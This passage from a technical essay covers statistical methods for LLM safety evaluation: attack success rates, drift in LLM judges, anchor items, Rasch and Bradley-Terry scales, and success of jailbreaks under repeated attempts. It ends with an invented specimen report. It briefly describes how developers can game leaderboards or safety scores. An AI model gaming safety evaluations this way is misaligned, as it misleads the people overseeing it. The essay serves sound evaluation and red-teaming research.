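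The last option is to report rates instead. An attack success rate doesn't require transitivity, because the judge assesses each response separately. For prompts, the evaluator can report how often judges chose each one over a few named reference prompts. A result like "Judges chose this request over the lock-picking request 70% of the time" remains true even if no scale fits the rest of the data.

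## Keeping scores comparable when the judge changes

A result such as a judge choosing one request over another 70% of the time describes one judge at one time. Developers update and retire the models used as judges, and evaluators rewrite the judges' instructions. If the attack success rate then rises from 4% to 7%, the tested model may have become less safe, or the judge may have become stricter. Paired comparisons protect against only some of these changes.

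### What can change in a judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use a formula that helps to separate the possibilities. Judge v gives item x the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v·z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) lists how the item does on each criterion, such as how much usable detail a response contains and how offensive it is. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and w_v·z(x) is the weighted sum. The judge adds an offset b_v, and an increasing function g_v turns the total into a score. An update can change the offset, the weights or the function.

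Suppose a judge's harm scores for a model's responses are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the judge flags every response that scores above 0. The ASR is then 15.9%. If an update to the judge adds 0.5 to every score, the ASR almost doubles to 30.9%, although the responses are the same. In a paired comparison, both responses gain 0.5, so the difference between them, and therefore the verdict, doesn't change.

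An offset also distorts the gap between two ASRs. A safer model whose responses average −2 would go from 2.3% to 6.7%, so the gap between the models would widen from 13.6 to 24.2 percentage points. Converting each ASR back into a position on the bell curve can also cancel the offset, if the same judge assessed both models and the normal distribution is roughly right. The models would then be 1 unit apart both before and after the update.

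Changing a judge's instructions can have much the same effect as an offset. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five language models judge records of AI agents' actions under a strict safety policy and a lenient one. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. A pure offset would produce this pattern, but so would any other change that lowered every score.

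A change of weights is harder to undo. Suppose response X has 2 for detail and 0 for offensiveness, and response Y has 1 for detail and 2 for offensiveness. If detail has a weight of 1 and offensiveness a weight of 0.25, X totals 2 and Y totals 1.5, so the judge picks X as more harmful. If an update raises the weight on offensiveness to 0.75, Y totals 2.5 and the judge picks Y. No formula can convert the old totals into the new ones, because two responses with the same old total can have different new totals. For example, a response with 1.5 for detail and 0 for offensiveness tied with Y before the update, but its total stays at 1.5 while Y's rises to 2.5.

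If g_v becomes flatter, the judge gives different items the same score. A judge that rates nearly every response 4 out of 5 produces an ASR near 100% if a 4 counts as a success and near 0% if only a 5 does. Paired comparisons might still distinguish the items, because the judge never has to produce a score.

The formula has no term for the judge's noise, but that noise sets the unit of a scale built from comparisons. If a new judge had half the noise, two prompts that used to be 1 apart in log-odds would be 2 apart, and an evaluator might conclude that the difference in harm had doubled. Noise also affects percentages. If the spread in the first example included noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, halving that noise would lower the ASR from 15.9% to 12.1%.

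So comparisons reliably cancel only the offset, and the other changes need a repair.

| Change in the judge | Effect on ASR | Effect on comparisons | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Rises or falls | None | Convert the ratings, or re-judge old responses |
| Weights on criteria | Rises or falls | Some pairs reverse | Re-judge old items |
| Flatter scores | Can jump towards 0% or 100% | Possibly none | Don't use the judge for ratings |
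| Noise | Rises or falls | Same order, different distances | Rescale the distances, or re-judge old items |

### How often a judge disagrees with itself

To tell whether an update changed a judge, an evaluator first needs to know how much the judge's verdicts vary without an update. Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same records, with randomness set as low as possible. Two runs disagreed on 0.7% of records for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.0% for DeepSeek V3.2, 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini and 6.3% for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records, so the rates for plain refusals are probably lower.

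Newer judges have a similar problem. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, repeatedly sent the same requests and emails to several safety judges. The language-model judges, including GPT-6 Astra, changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts. Jev, a judge that returns probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text, changed 1.0% of its verdicts on requests and none on emails.

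If a judge had a 3% chance of flagging each harmless response, two runs of the judge would disagree on about 6% of them. A 3% false positive rate could also hide the differences between very safe models. In practice, the disagreements probably cluster on borderline responses, so an evaluator should measure how often repeat runs disagree on the kinds of response that models give in the test.

Comparisons also vary between runs. In Yagubyan's test of nearly equal answers, the judge's verdict on 28% of the questions differed from its usual one in more than 20% of runs.

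Rewording a judge's instructions can add to these differences even if the meaning stays the same. When Weng and colleagues moved the policy's exceptions to the front, the share of verdicts that DeepSeek V3.2 changed was 9.1 percentage points higher than between identical runs. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such increase. Across the rewordings, the records' safety scores stayed in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, but 2.9% to 7.4% of records switched between pass and fail. An evaluator should therefore treat an edited prompt as a new judge until a test shows otherwise.

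### What happened in real updates

Zhang and Yang tested three updates to open-weight models by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. The proposals came from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The researchers checked how much of the top 30% changed when the new version replaced the old one. They also ran each version twice to see how much would have changed without an update.

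| Update | Change in the top 30% | Change beyond repeat error | Average shift, in standard deviations | Pairs tied under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points | 0.33 more lenient | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points | 0.11 stricter | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points | 0.45 more lenient | 86% |

Qwen's scores mostly shifted by a constant amount, and much of the turnover in its top 30% would have happened anyway. Gemma's average shift was small enough to be chance, but its ranking of the proposals changed a lot. Gemma's new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third.

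The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have called it more lenient, although its scores had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals. Its written comments still differed from one proposal to the next, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. A judge like this might still compare two items correctly, but Zhang and Yang did not test that.

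The collapse also depended on the task and the wording. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in Mistral's scores, and the same version gave varied scores when it reviewed code. So we can't use the results for research proposals to predict how an update will affect judgments of harm, but they do show that an update can change more than the offset.

The updates also show that newer judges are not always stricter, contrary to a common assumption. In two later tests, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's more capable "pro" model was 0.42 more lenient than its "flash" model. Switching to another developer's model was usually more disruptive than an update. Across 12 such switches among the open-weight judges, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed.

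The formula assumes that both versions detect the same qualities in an item, which is often false. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' written reasons for proposals whose scores had moved by at least one point. The reasons were the same in substance for 46% of these proposals with Qwen, 19% with Gemma and 16% with Mistral. A new judge of harm might detect a dangerous instruction that the old one missed, and an evaluator would not want to correct for that improvement.

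*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), which Zhang and Yang call the closest earlier work, compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 as judges on three sets of paired answers and one set of ratings. Only two of 18 steps from one judge to the next clearly improved accuracy. Both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, on different sets of pairs. On the paired data, successive MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

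Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each is right on 80% of pairs but they make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 40% of pairs. Order bias also differs between judges. On one set of pairs, reversing the order within each pair changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax M2.7, the newest release tested. Unless the evaluator shows every pair in both orders, a change in order bias could look like a change in the models being evaluated.

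Yang and colleagues also found that repeated votes from one judge did little to improve accuracy. Taking the majority of five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on the same pairs from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Repeated votes can make a new judge more consistent without bringing its verdicts closer to the old judge's.

All of these answers were responses to general requests, not harmful ones.

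### Re-judging stored responses

An evaluator who has kept the old responses can rescore all of them with the new judge. Every date's ASR then has the same offset, weights and noise, so rescoring fixes more than switching to comparisons would. It also preserves any improvement in the judge, which would be lost by converting new scores to match the old judge's.

Paired comparisons have no practical advantage over ratings for tracking models over time when the judge changes. To compare this year's model with last year's, the new judge needs saved or newly generated responses from last year's model. An evaluator who has those responses can also have the new judge rate them.

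*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much a guardrail contributes to refusals, collected responses with GPT-5 nano as the judge and later rescored all the saved responses with GPT-5 mini. The difference in attack success between the study's two conditions kept the same direction for all ten combinations of model and attack where the rates still had room to rise. A larger check with four judges also gave the same direction every time. But the rates differed, because the judges disagreed about whether a response counts as a jailbreak if it provides the structure of an attack without the harmful part.

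Two judges can flag very different shares of the same responses. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) ran two safety classifiers on 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. A rule that blocks release above 1% would therefore reject the model if Granite Guardian were the judge and approve it if HarmBench's classifier were. In a hand-labelled sample of other responses from the same model, most of Granite Guardian's flags were wrong, but HarmBench's classifier missed many harmful responses, so neither rate can be treated as the true one.

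Biroli's statistical model gives each prompt a barrier, which is roughly the negative logarithm of its success rate. The same family of distributions described the prompts under both judges, but the average barrier rose from 3.07 to 6.53 and the standard deviation rose from 0.55 to 1.16. Adding a constant to the old barriers would have matched the new average but not the wider spread. Even when two judges produce distributions of the same shape, they can rank individual prompts differently.

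Re-judging has other limits. Outsiders can't do it if an evaluator published only percentages. It also doesn't remove errors that vary between the tested models, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues identified when judging at a single date. The workload also grows, since an evaluator who collects 5,000 responses each quarter has 60,000 to re-judge after three years. That is manageable for a language model but not for a panel of people.

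### Linking scales with anchor items

An alternative that takes less work is to use anchor items, which are prompts or responses that the evaluator keeps unchanged and gives to every new judge. Anchor items are also needed to relate scales built from comparisons to each other. If one judge compared prompts in March and another compared different prompts in September, the two scales have unrelated zeros and possibly different units, so a position of 2 on one can't be compared with a position of 2 on the other.

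To link the scales, the evaluator has the new judge compare the anchors with the new prompts and with each other. After fitting the new scale, the evaluator finds the line that best converts the anchors' new positions into their old ones:

old position = γ × new position + δ.

The multiplier γ corrects the unit and δ corrects the origin. Suppose three anchors were at 0, 1 and 3 on the old scale and are at −1, 1 and 5 on the new one. The new distances are twice as large, so γ is 0.5, and δ is also 0.5. A new prompt at 4 on the new scale would be at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 on the old one.

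The anchors also show whether the conversion is justified. Suppose the conversion predicts that a fourth anchor, at 2 on the old scale, will be at 3 on the new one. If the new judge puts it at 0, below an anchor it used to beat, a change of origin or unit cannot explain the reversal. One such reversal may be due to chance. If many anchors change order by more than repeat error would explain, the judge's criteria have probably changed, and the evaluator should re-judge the old items instead of converting their scores.

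An evaluator can fix the origin of the scale with one anchor but needs two to fix the unit as well. With only two, the evaluator can detect a change in ranking only if the anchors themselves swap places. The two anchors also need to be far apart, because any error in the distance between them makes the unit uncertain. If each anchor's position has a standard error of 0.2 and the two are 1 apart, the standard error of the distance is 0.28, so the unit is uncertain by 28%. If they are 4 apart, it is uncertain by only 7%. Comparisons between distant anchors are lopsided and therefore imprecise, so the evaluator also needs anchors in between.

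Converting ratings can widen the gap between judge versions when the anchors cover too narrow a range. Zhang and Yang used 24 anchors to estimate a line for converting Gemma's old ratings into new ones, but the old version had rated every anchor between 6 and 8. The estimated slope was 2.5, and applying the line to other proposals increased the average gap between the versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

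More representative items helped, but not always by much. A line based on 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average shift for Qwen, but for Gemma a line based on 80 typically removed only a quarter. For both models, the best line for the whole set explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Linking can therefore correct the average while leaving many individual scores wrong. This test used ratings, and nobody has run it on comparisons of harm.

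The number of anchors needed depends on their purpose. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 were enough to diagnose a judge that was still working normally, if the set was deliberately chosen to include both sound and flawed proposals. When eight anchors were chosen at random, 62% of the sets lacked either sound or flawed proposals, so they couldn't be used to check whether the judge still told the two apart. Zhang and Yang recommend using a larger set to check results near a decision threshold.

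For refusals, a comparable set of anchors would include plain refusals, complete harmful answers and several kinds of partial answer. It should also cover different types of harm, because a judge's scoring may change for one type and not another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at identifying explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Anchors with only violent content could miss a change in how a judge scores financial advice.

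Zhang and Yang suggest using the anchors to make three checks in order. The first is whether the new judge still gives different scores to clearly different items. If it doesn't, they advise against using it. The second is whether the order of the items has changed by more than repeat error. If it has, they recommend re-scoring. If it hasn't, the third check is whether the average has moved, in which case they recommend converting the scores.

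When the judge was updated from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed on whether a fixed cutoff was met for 33% of 220 proposals. Converting the scores using 48 anchors reduced this to 19%. The anchors understated the disagreement, since only 12.5% of them moved across the cutoff between versions. The conversion also couldn't improve the choice of the top 30%, because it kept the proposals in their old order.

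### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Anchors can also reveal an unannounced change to the judge. Developers sometimes update the model behind a service without telling its users, so an evaluator who sees a system's scores worsen may not know whether the system or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with a fixed set of anchor responses that people have already rated. After every few new responses, the current judge rates a randomly chosen anchor. The monitored system can't affect these old responses, so if the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones changes systematically, the judge must have changed.

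It is hard to tell when the gap has changed by more than chance. An ordinary significance test, repeated often enough, will eventually give a significant result even if nothing has changed. Li found that repeating the test after every anchor raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing changed.

Li's method instead places several series of bets with imaginary money. Each series starts with one unit, and each bet stakes part of the money on the next anchor's gap being above, or below, its original average. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money in a series ever grows a hundredfold, triggering a false alarm, is at most 1%. In the main experiment, the judge rated five qualities and Li ran one series in each direction for each quality, so the ten series together had at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

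A separate system alarm monitors the scores of new responses. If only this alarm goes off, Li's rule attributes the change to the system. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a waiting period after the system alarm, the rule attributes the change to the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a changed judge also affects the scores of new responses and can set off the system alarm first.

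Li tested the method on ratings of assistant responses, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through each run. With 200 anchors and one anchor rating after every five responses, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 responses after the switch. With 50 anchors and one anchor rating after every 20 responses, it detected the change in only four runs. The new judge was slightly more lenient, and the system alarm was triggered only by falling scores, so this change was unlikely to be mistaken for a worse system.

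In a harder test, the judge stayed the same but its instructions became stricter. The scores of new responses fell, as they would have if the system had become worse. With a waiting period of 300 responses, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other ten. In half of the runs, the system had also become worse. The method still attributes the drop to the judge when both have changed, so an evaluator has to check the system again after correcting for the change in the judge.

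On a second dataset, made up of summaries of online posts, the stricter instructions lowered scores more than they had on the first. The method attributed the change in scores to the judge in every run with those instructions, and it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 50 of 60 runs.

A safety monitor would watch for a rise in verdicts of "harmful", so a judge that became stricter would be the easiest to mistake for a less safe model. Most new responses would be refusals, but the anchors would have to include plenty of borderline and harmful responses, because a judge can become much stricter about partial answers without changing its verdicts on plain refusals. Li also pools all the anchors, which makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. An evaluator who expects a judge to change only on chemistry questions, for example, would need enough chemistry anchors to test them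 separately.

The human ratings can also become outdated. If an organisation decides that a certain kind of medical advice is no longer harmful, a judge that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels and set off the alarm. The evaluator then has to relabel the anchors under the new policy and remeasure the judge's usual gap before monitoring resumes.

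## From relative positions to a statement about risk

Anchor items keep positions comparable from one date to the next, but they don't show whether any model is safe enough. Suppose two models fail independently, one on 1% of harmful prompts and the other on 2%, and a judge compares their responses. If the evaluator drops the pairs in which both models refuse or both fail, a Bradley-Terry fit puts the models 0.70 apart. Failure rates of 34% and 51% would give the same gap. The scale has no zero, so all the models could get worse together without changing position.

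Model-prompt contests are less exposed to this problem because θ − b determines the probability of refusal. But suppose every model becomes one unit less resistant, and the evaluator refits the scale with the average resistance set to zero. The models keep their positions, and every prompt appears one unit harder. To detect the decline, the evaluator has to hold the prompt difficulties at their values from the earlier fit.

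A harm scale built from prompt comparisons contains no yes/no verdicts at all, so the evaluator has to add some judgment that isn't relative.

### Adding a fixed point

One option is to have experts pick several requests that a policy only just allows and several that it only just forbids. The judge then compares these with the other prompts. Suppose the allowed requests score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and the forbidden ones score 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9. The policy's threshold then lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. A prompt at 2.5 with a standard error of 0.3 is clearly above it, while a prompt at 1.1 needs a human decision.

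This only works if the policy is based on the same quality that the judge compares. A policy may forbid a request for legal reasons even though fulfilling it would do little harm, and that request would be ranked among the allowed ones. If the scores of allowed and forbidden items overlap by more than the errors in those scores can explain, no single cutoff reproduces the policy, though separate cutoffs for each type of harm might. The experts also have to agree with each other, which is hardest for the borderline items they need to pick.

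The method of successive intervals, which grew out of Thurstone's work, puts category boundaries on the same scale as the items. *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models* (Adams and Messick, 1957) sets out how it works. Many judges sort each item into ordered categories, such as harmless, borderline, harmful and severe. If an item has position h and noise σ, the share of judges who place it below a boundary t is Φ((t − h)/σ).

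Suppose 16% of judges call request A harmless, 50% call it borderline or less, and 93% call it harmful or less. On the normal curve, these shares correspond to −1, 0 and 1.5. If we place A at 0 and set the standard deviation of the noise to 1, these values are the positions of the three boundaries between categories, so "borderline" spans 1 unit and "harmful" spans 1.5. For request B, the shares are 2%, 16% and 69%, which correspond to −2, −1 and 0.5. Each value is 1 lower than for A, so B is at 1, one unit above the boundary between borderline and harmful.

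Stevens dismissed the assumption of normal noise as "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". Adams and Messick replied that it can be tested. An analyst can always place the boundaries so that one item's verdicts fit a normal curve, but the verdicts on every other item must then fit a normal curve with the same boundaries. In the example, the upper gap between boundaries is 1.5 times the lower one for both requests. If only 50% of judges had placed B below the top boundary, its two gaps would have been equal, and no normal curve would have fitted B's verdicts with those shared boundaries. The test needs at least four categories, because three have only two boundaries and so only one gap.

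The method also estimates each item's noise separately, which the simplest Thurstone model can't do. The scale's origin and unit are still arbitrary, but the distance from an item to a boundary doesn't depend on the origin. The main risk is that the boundaries move. If a judge becomes stricter, all the boundaries shift, just as a stricter judge raises an ASR.

The third approach is to fit yes/no labels and comparisons together. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this to train a chatbot. Crowdworkers labelled each response safe or unsafe, then ranked responses to the same prompt by how harmless they were. From these judgments, a language model called the cost model learned to assign each response a cost C. Training minimised the average, over all pairs, of

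−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w·C_w) − log σ(s_l·C_l),

where w is the more harmful response, l is the less harmful one, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry term. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response at a cost of 0, on the border between safe and unsafe. A response with a cost of 2 should get the label "unsafe" 88% of the time, and the judge should find it more harmful than a response at 0.5 82% of the time.

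The formula assumes that labels and comparisons are equally noisy. If people are consistent in labeling responses safe or unsafe but find close pairs hard to compare, the fitted costs are a compromise between two different units. On test data from all three rounds of training, the cost model matched 85.8% of the labels and 70.4% of the comparisons.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that when both responses are harmless, the comparison still forces one to have a higher cost than the other. This is true, but the higher cost can still be negative, because the labels pull both costs below zero. The paper also gives examples of safe responses that the earlier cost model scored as unsafe, with costs of 0.70 and 0.80. That model matched the labels only 85.8% of the time, so some errors like these are unsurprising.

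Even when zero marks the line between safe and harmful responses, the average cost does not give the share of responses that are harmful. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 even though ten responses are harmful. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce and limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the threshold at zero and adds a constraint meant to hold with high confidence, but the method still depends on the cost model being right.

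Dai and colleagues also reported their results both ways. In human comparisons, the final model gained 238 Elo points for harmlessness over the original, which means people would judge it less harmful about 80% of the time. The share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, a figure that readers could not have calculated from the Elo gain.

### From resistance to an expected rate

To turn a model's resistance into a failure rate, the evaluator has to specify a mix of prompts. The Rasch formula gives the chance of failure at each difficulty, and the expected failure rate is the average of those chances over the mix. The table shows this calculation for two models and 1,000 prompts, of which 700 are plain requests, 250 are reworded and 50 use a strong jailbreak.

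| Prompts | Difficulty | Expected failures, θ = 1 | Expected failures, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 plain | −3 | 12.6 | 4.7 |
| 250 reworded | 0 | 67.2 | 29.8 |
| 50 jailbreaks | 2 | 36.6 | 25.0 |
| All 1,000 | | 116.4 (11.6%) | 59.5 (5.9%) |

If the mix were 950 plain requests, 40 reworded ones and 10 jailbreaks, the expected rates would be 3.5% and 1.6%. A resistance of 2 is therefore compatible with many failure rates, and anyone who reports only one of them should state the assumed mix of prompts.

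Putting the average difficulty into the formula gives the wrong failure rate, because a few hard prompts cause most of the failures. In the table's mix, the average difficulty is −2, which gives a failure rate of 1.8% for the more resistant model instead of 5.9%.

The evaluator also has to add back any prompts that the analysis dropped because every model refused them. If there were 2,000 of these and the new model refuses them too, it has 59.5 expected failures out of 3,000 prompts, a rate of 2.0%.

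Converted rates are approximate. On the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues fitted, the predicted safety scores of individual prompts had typical errors of up to 4 percentage points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a flexible curve instead of the formula to predict full scores for refusal strictness from 25 chosen prompts. Their typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for 25 random prompts. Errors of this size are small enough for following a model through development, but too large for checking it against a 1% ceiling.

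### When the attacker tries again

An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, since 1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63. An average failure rate of 1% across prompts implies this 63% only if every prompt has the same chance of failure. An evaluator can't check that with only one response per prompt, which is all the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues contain.

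*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to describe how an attack's chance of success varies across prompts. The parameter α controls how many prompts have a chance close to zero. The table shows the model's results for three cases with the same average chance of success.

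| Spread of the 1% average | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Moderate spread (α = 1) | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| A few weak prompts (α = 0.1) | 1% | 22% | 37% |

For many attempts N, the share of prompts that never succeed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). An evaluator who has made n attempts per prompt can therefore estimate the success rate after N attempts as

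1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts)·(n/N)^α.

If half the prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.3, or 75%. Feng and colleagues used data from 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000, and their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The estimate applies only to the attack, model, judge and prompts in the data.

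The ranking of two attacks can also reverse, as it did on Vicuna 7B. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to a prompt's text succeeded less often than a competing attack on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. An estimate of resistance based on single attempts gives no information about such a reversal.

### Pools and selective entry

Positions built from comparisons also depend on which other models take part. If positions are set to average zero, adding three weak models raises the position of every existing model, even though none of those models has changed. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, avoids this by comparing each new model with the same 20 anchor models on the same 70 items. It fits each new model separately, so other new models can't affect its score. It also gives the anchor set a version number and treats scores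 as comparable only under the same anchors, judge and code. The final score, which runs from 0 to 10, is still relative, since a 5 means that a model is average for the group in that fit.

Developers can exploit a relative scale by choosing what to enter. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

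LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlap. It estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena operates the leaderboard and several of the critics work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

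The two positions can be reconciled. The overlap shows that the gap between the copies could be luck, and picking the highest-scoring copy favours lucky scores. Each copy's standard error was about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high, which is equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons against an equally good model. More votes reduce both the error and this advantage, so the effect is small for a well-tested model, but it can decide a close ranking on the day of release.

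Choosing between genuinely different versions of a model favours whatever the voters like, though it isn't cheating in the same way. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on a test made from Arena prompts from 23.5% to 49.9% by training it on more Arena data, but its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objects that the win rate came from an automated judge instead of voters. In a safety comparison, a developer could similarly train a model to refuse in the tone the judge prefers.

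Removing a model from the pool can also distort the ranking. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the prompts gradually changed from one type of task to another, and removing one of the four models halfway through changed the final ranking. On a safety scale, a model that is retired before a new jailbreak appears keeps a position based on easier prompts.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the leaderboard's current policy, still allows developers to test several private versions, but marks their scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena also promises to publish a list of retired models. It reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores, but this can't replace the missing votes on how a retired model would handle new prompts.

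*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a model's estimated ability should not depend on which judges and prompts the evaluator happened to use. It proposes adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for the order of the answers and for each judge's bias toward particular models. Estimating a judge's bias requires several judges, because with only one, the evaluator can't distinguish the judge's bias toward a model from the model's quality.

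Developers can also game an ASR, for example by repeating an evaluation and publishing the lowest result. But a model's ASR on a fixed set of prompts doesn't change when evaluators add or remove other models.

### Which measure for which decision

| Decision | In favour of ASR | In favour of comparisons or a fitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Release against a fixed ceiling | The ceiling is itself a rate | Comparisons can show how serious the failures are |
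| Choice between two versions | Matched prompts allow a sensitive test | Comparisons can separate failures that differ in degree |
| Trend over several years | A new judge can re-judge stored responses | A fitted scale can link overlapping sets of prompts |
| Ranking of prompts by harm | None, since ASR measures models' behaviour | Comparisons measure harm directly |

For a release decision, attack success rate (ASR) has to be the main measure, and its ceiling should be set for a specified number of attempts. The evaluator also needs enough prompts to show that the model is below the ceiling. If a model fails on none of 300 independent prompts, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. A fitted scale doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed unless its predictions about easy prompts are trustworthy.

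For a choice between two versions, comparisons are worth adding to the yes/no verdicts only when both versions often fail.

The strongest reason to use both a Rasch scale and raw attack success rates (ASRs) is to track a trend over several years. The prompts have to change over that time because old ones become too easy and new jailbreaks appear. An ASR on this year's prompts therefore isn't comparable with one from three years ago. A Rasch scale can link the two years' results if some prompts and models appear in both sets, and raw rates on a small, fixed set of prompts help check that link.

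Paired comparisons are the natural way to rank prompts by harm, though averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, may order the prompts just as well. The case for comparisons is stronger if the evaluator also wants to measure how far apart prompts are in harm or to place a policy threshold among them.

### A specimen report

The report below is invented. It compares two versions of a model on the 1,000 prompts from the conversion example, with 95% intervals in brackets.

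| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, one attempt per prompt | 116, or 11.6% (9.8–13.7%) | 60, or 6.0% (4.7–7.6%) |
| Failures on the 300 requests above the severe-harm line | 15, or 5.0% (3.1–8.1%) | 6, or 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) |
| Prompts with a failure in 100 attempts (random 200) | 88, or 44% (37–51%) | 62, or 31% (25–38%) |
| Failures in only this version | 89 | 33 |
| Resistance θ | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 2.0 (1.7–2.3) |

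| Method | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | One dated model release, third version of the instructions, lowest randomness; repeat runs disagreed on 1.2% of responses |
| Human check | People confirmed every counted failure in the single-attempt test and read 300 unflagged responses per version, none of them harmful |
| Resistance scale | Rasch model; difficulties fixed from an earlier fit to 40 models and treated as exact |
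| Fit of the resistance scale | On plain requests, version 2 failed 9 times against a predicted 4.7 |
| Harm scale | Bradley-Terry model; 10,000 random pairs of prompts, each in both orders |
| Fit of the harm scale | Where the fit predicted a 70–80% win rate on withheld pairs, the actual rate was 74%; there were no more cycles than in simulated data |
| Severe-harm line | Between 0.8 and 1.2, from 12 requests that experts placed on either side |
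| Anchors | 60 stored responses, with one verdict changed since the last evaluation; 25 prompts link the harm scale to the previous one |

Version 2 is clearly more resistant. The difference in resistance is 1.0, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, and a split as uneven as 89 to 33 would be very unlikely if the versions were equally safe. The extra failures on plain requests could be chance, since a count of nine or more would occur about one time in 20, but they are still a reason to use the raw rate for those requests instead of the fitted one.

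The 31% is also much lower than the 64% the fitted rates would imply if every attempt were independent. Version 2's failures therefore seem concentrated on particular prompts, and the developer can look for what those prompts have in common.

If the release rule allows failures on at most 1% of severe requests, version 2 hasn't met it. Its observed rate is 2.0%, and the interval reaches 4.3%.
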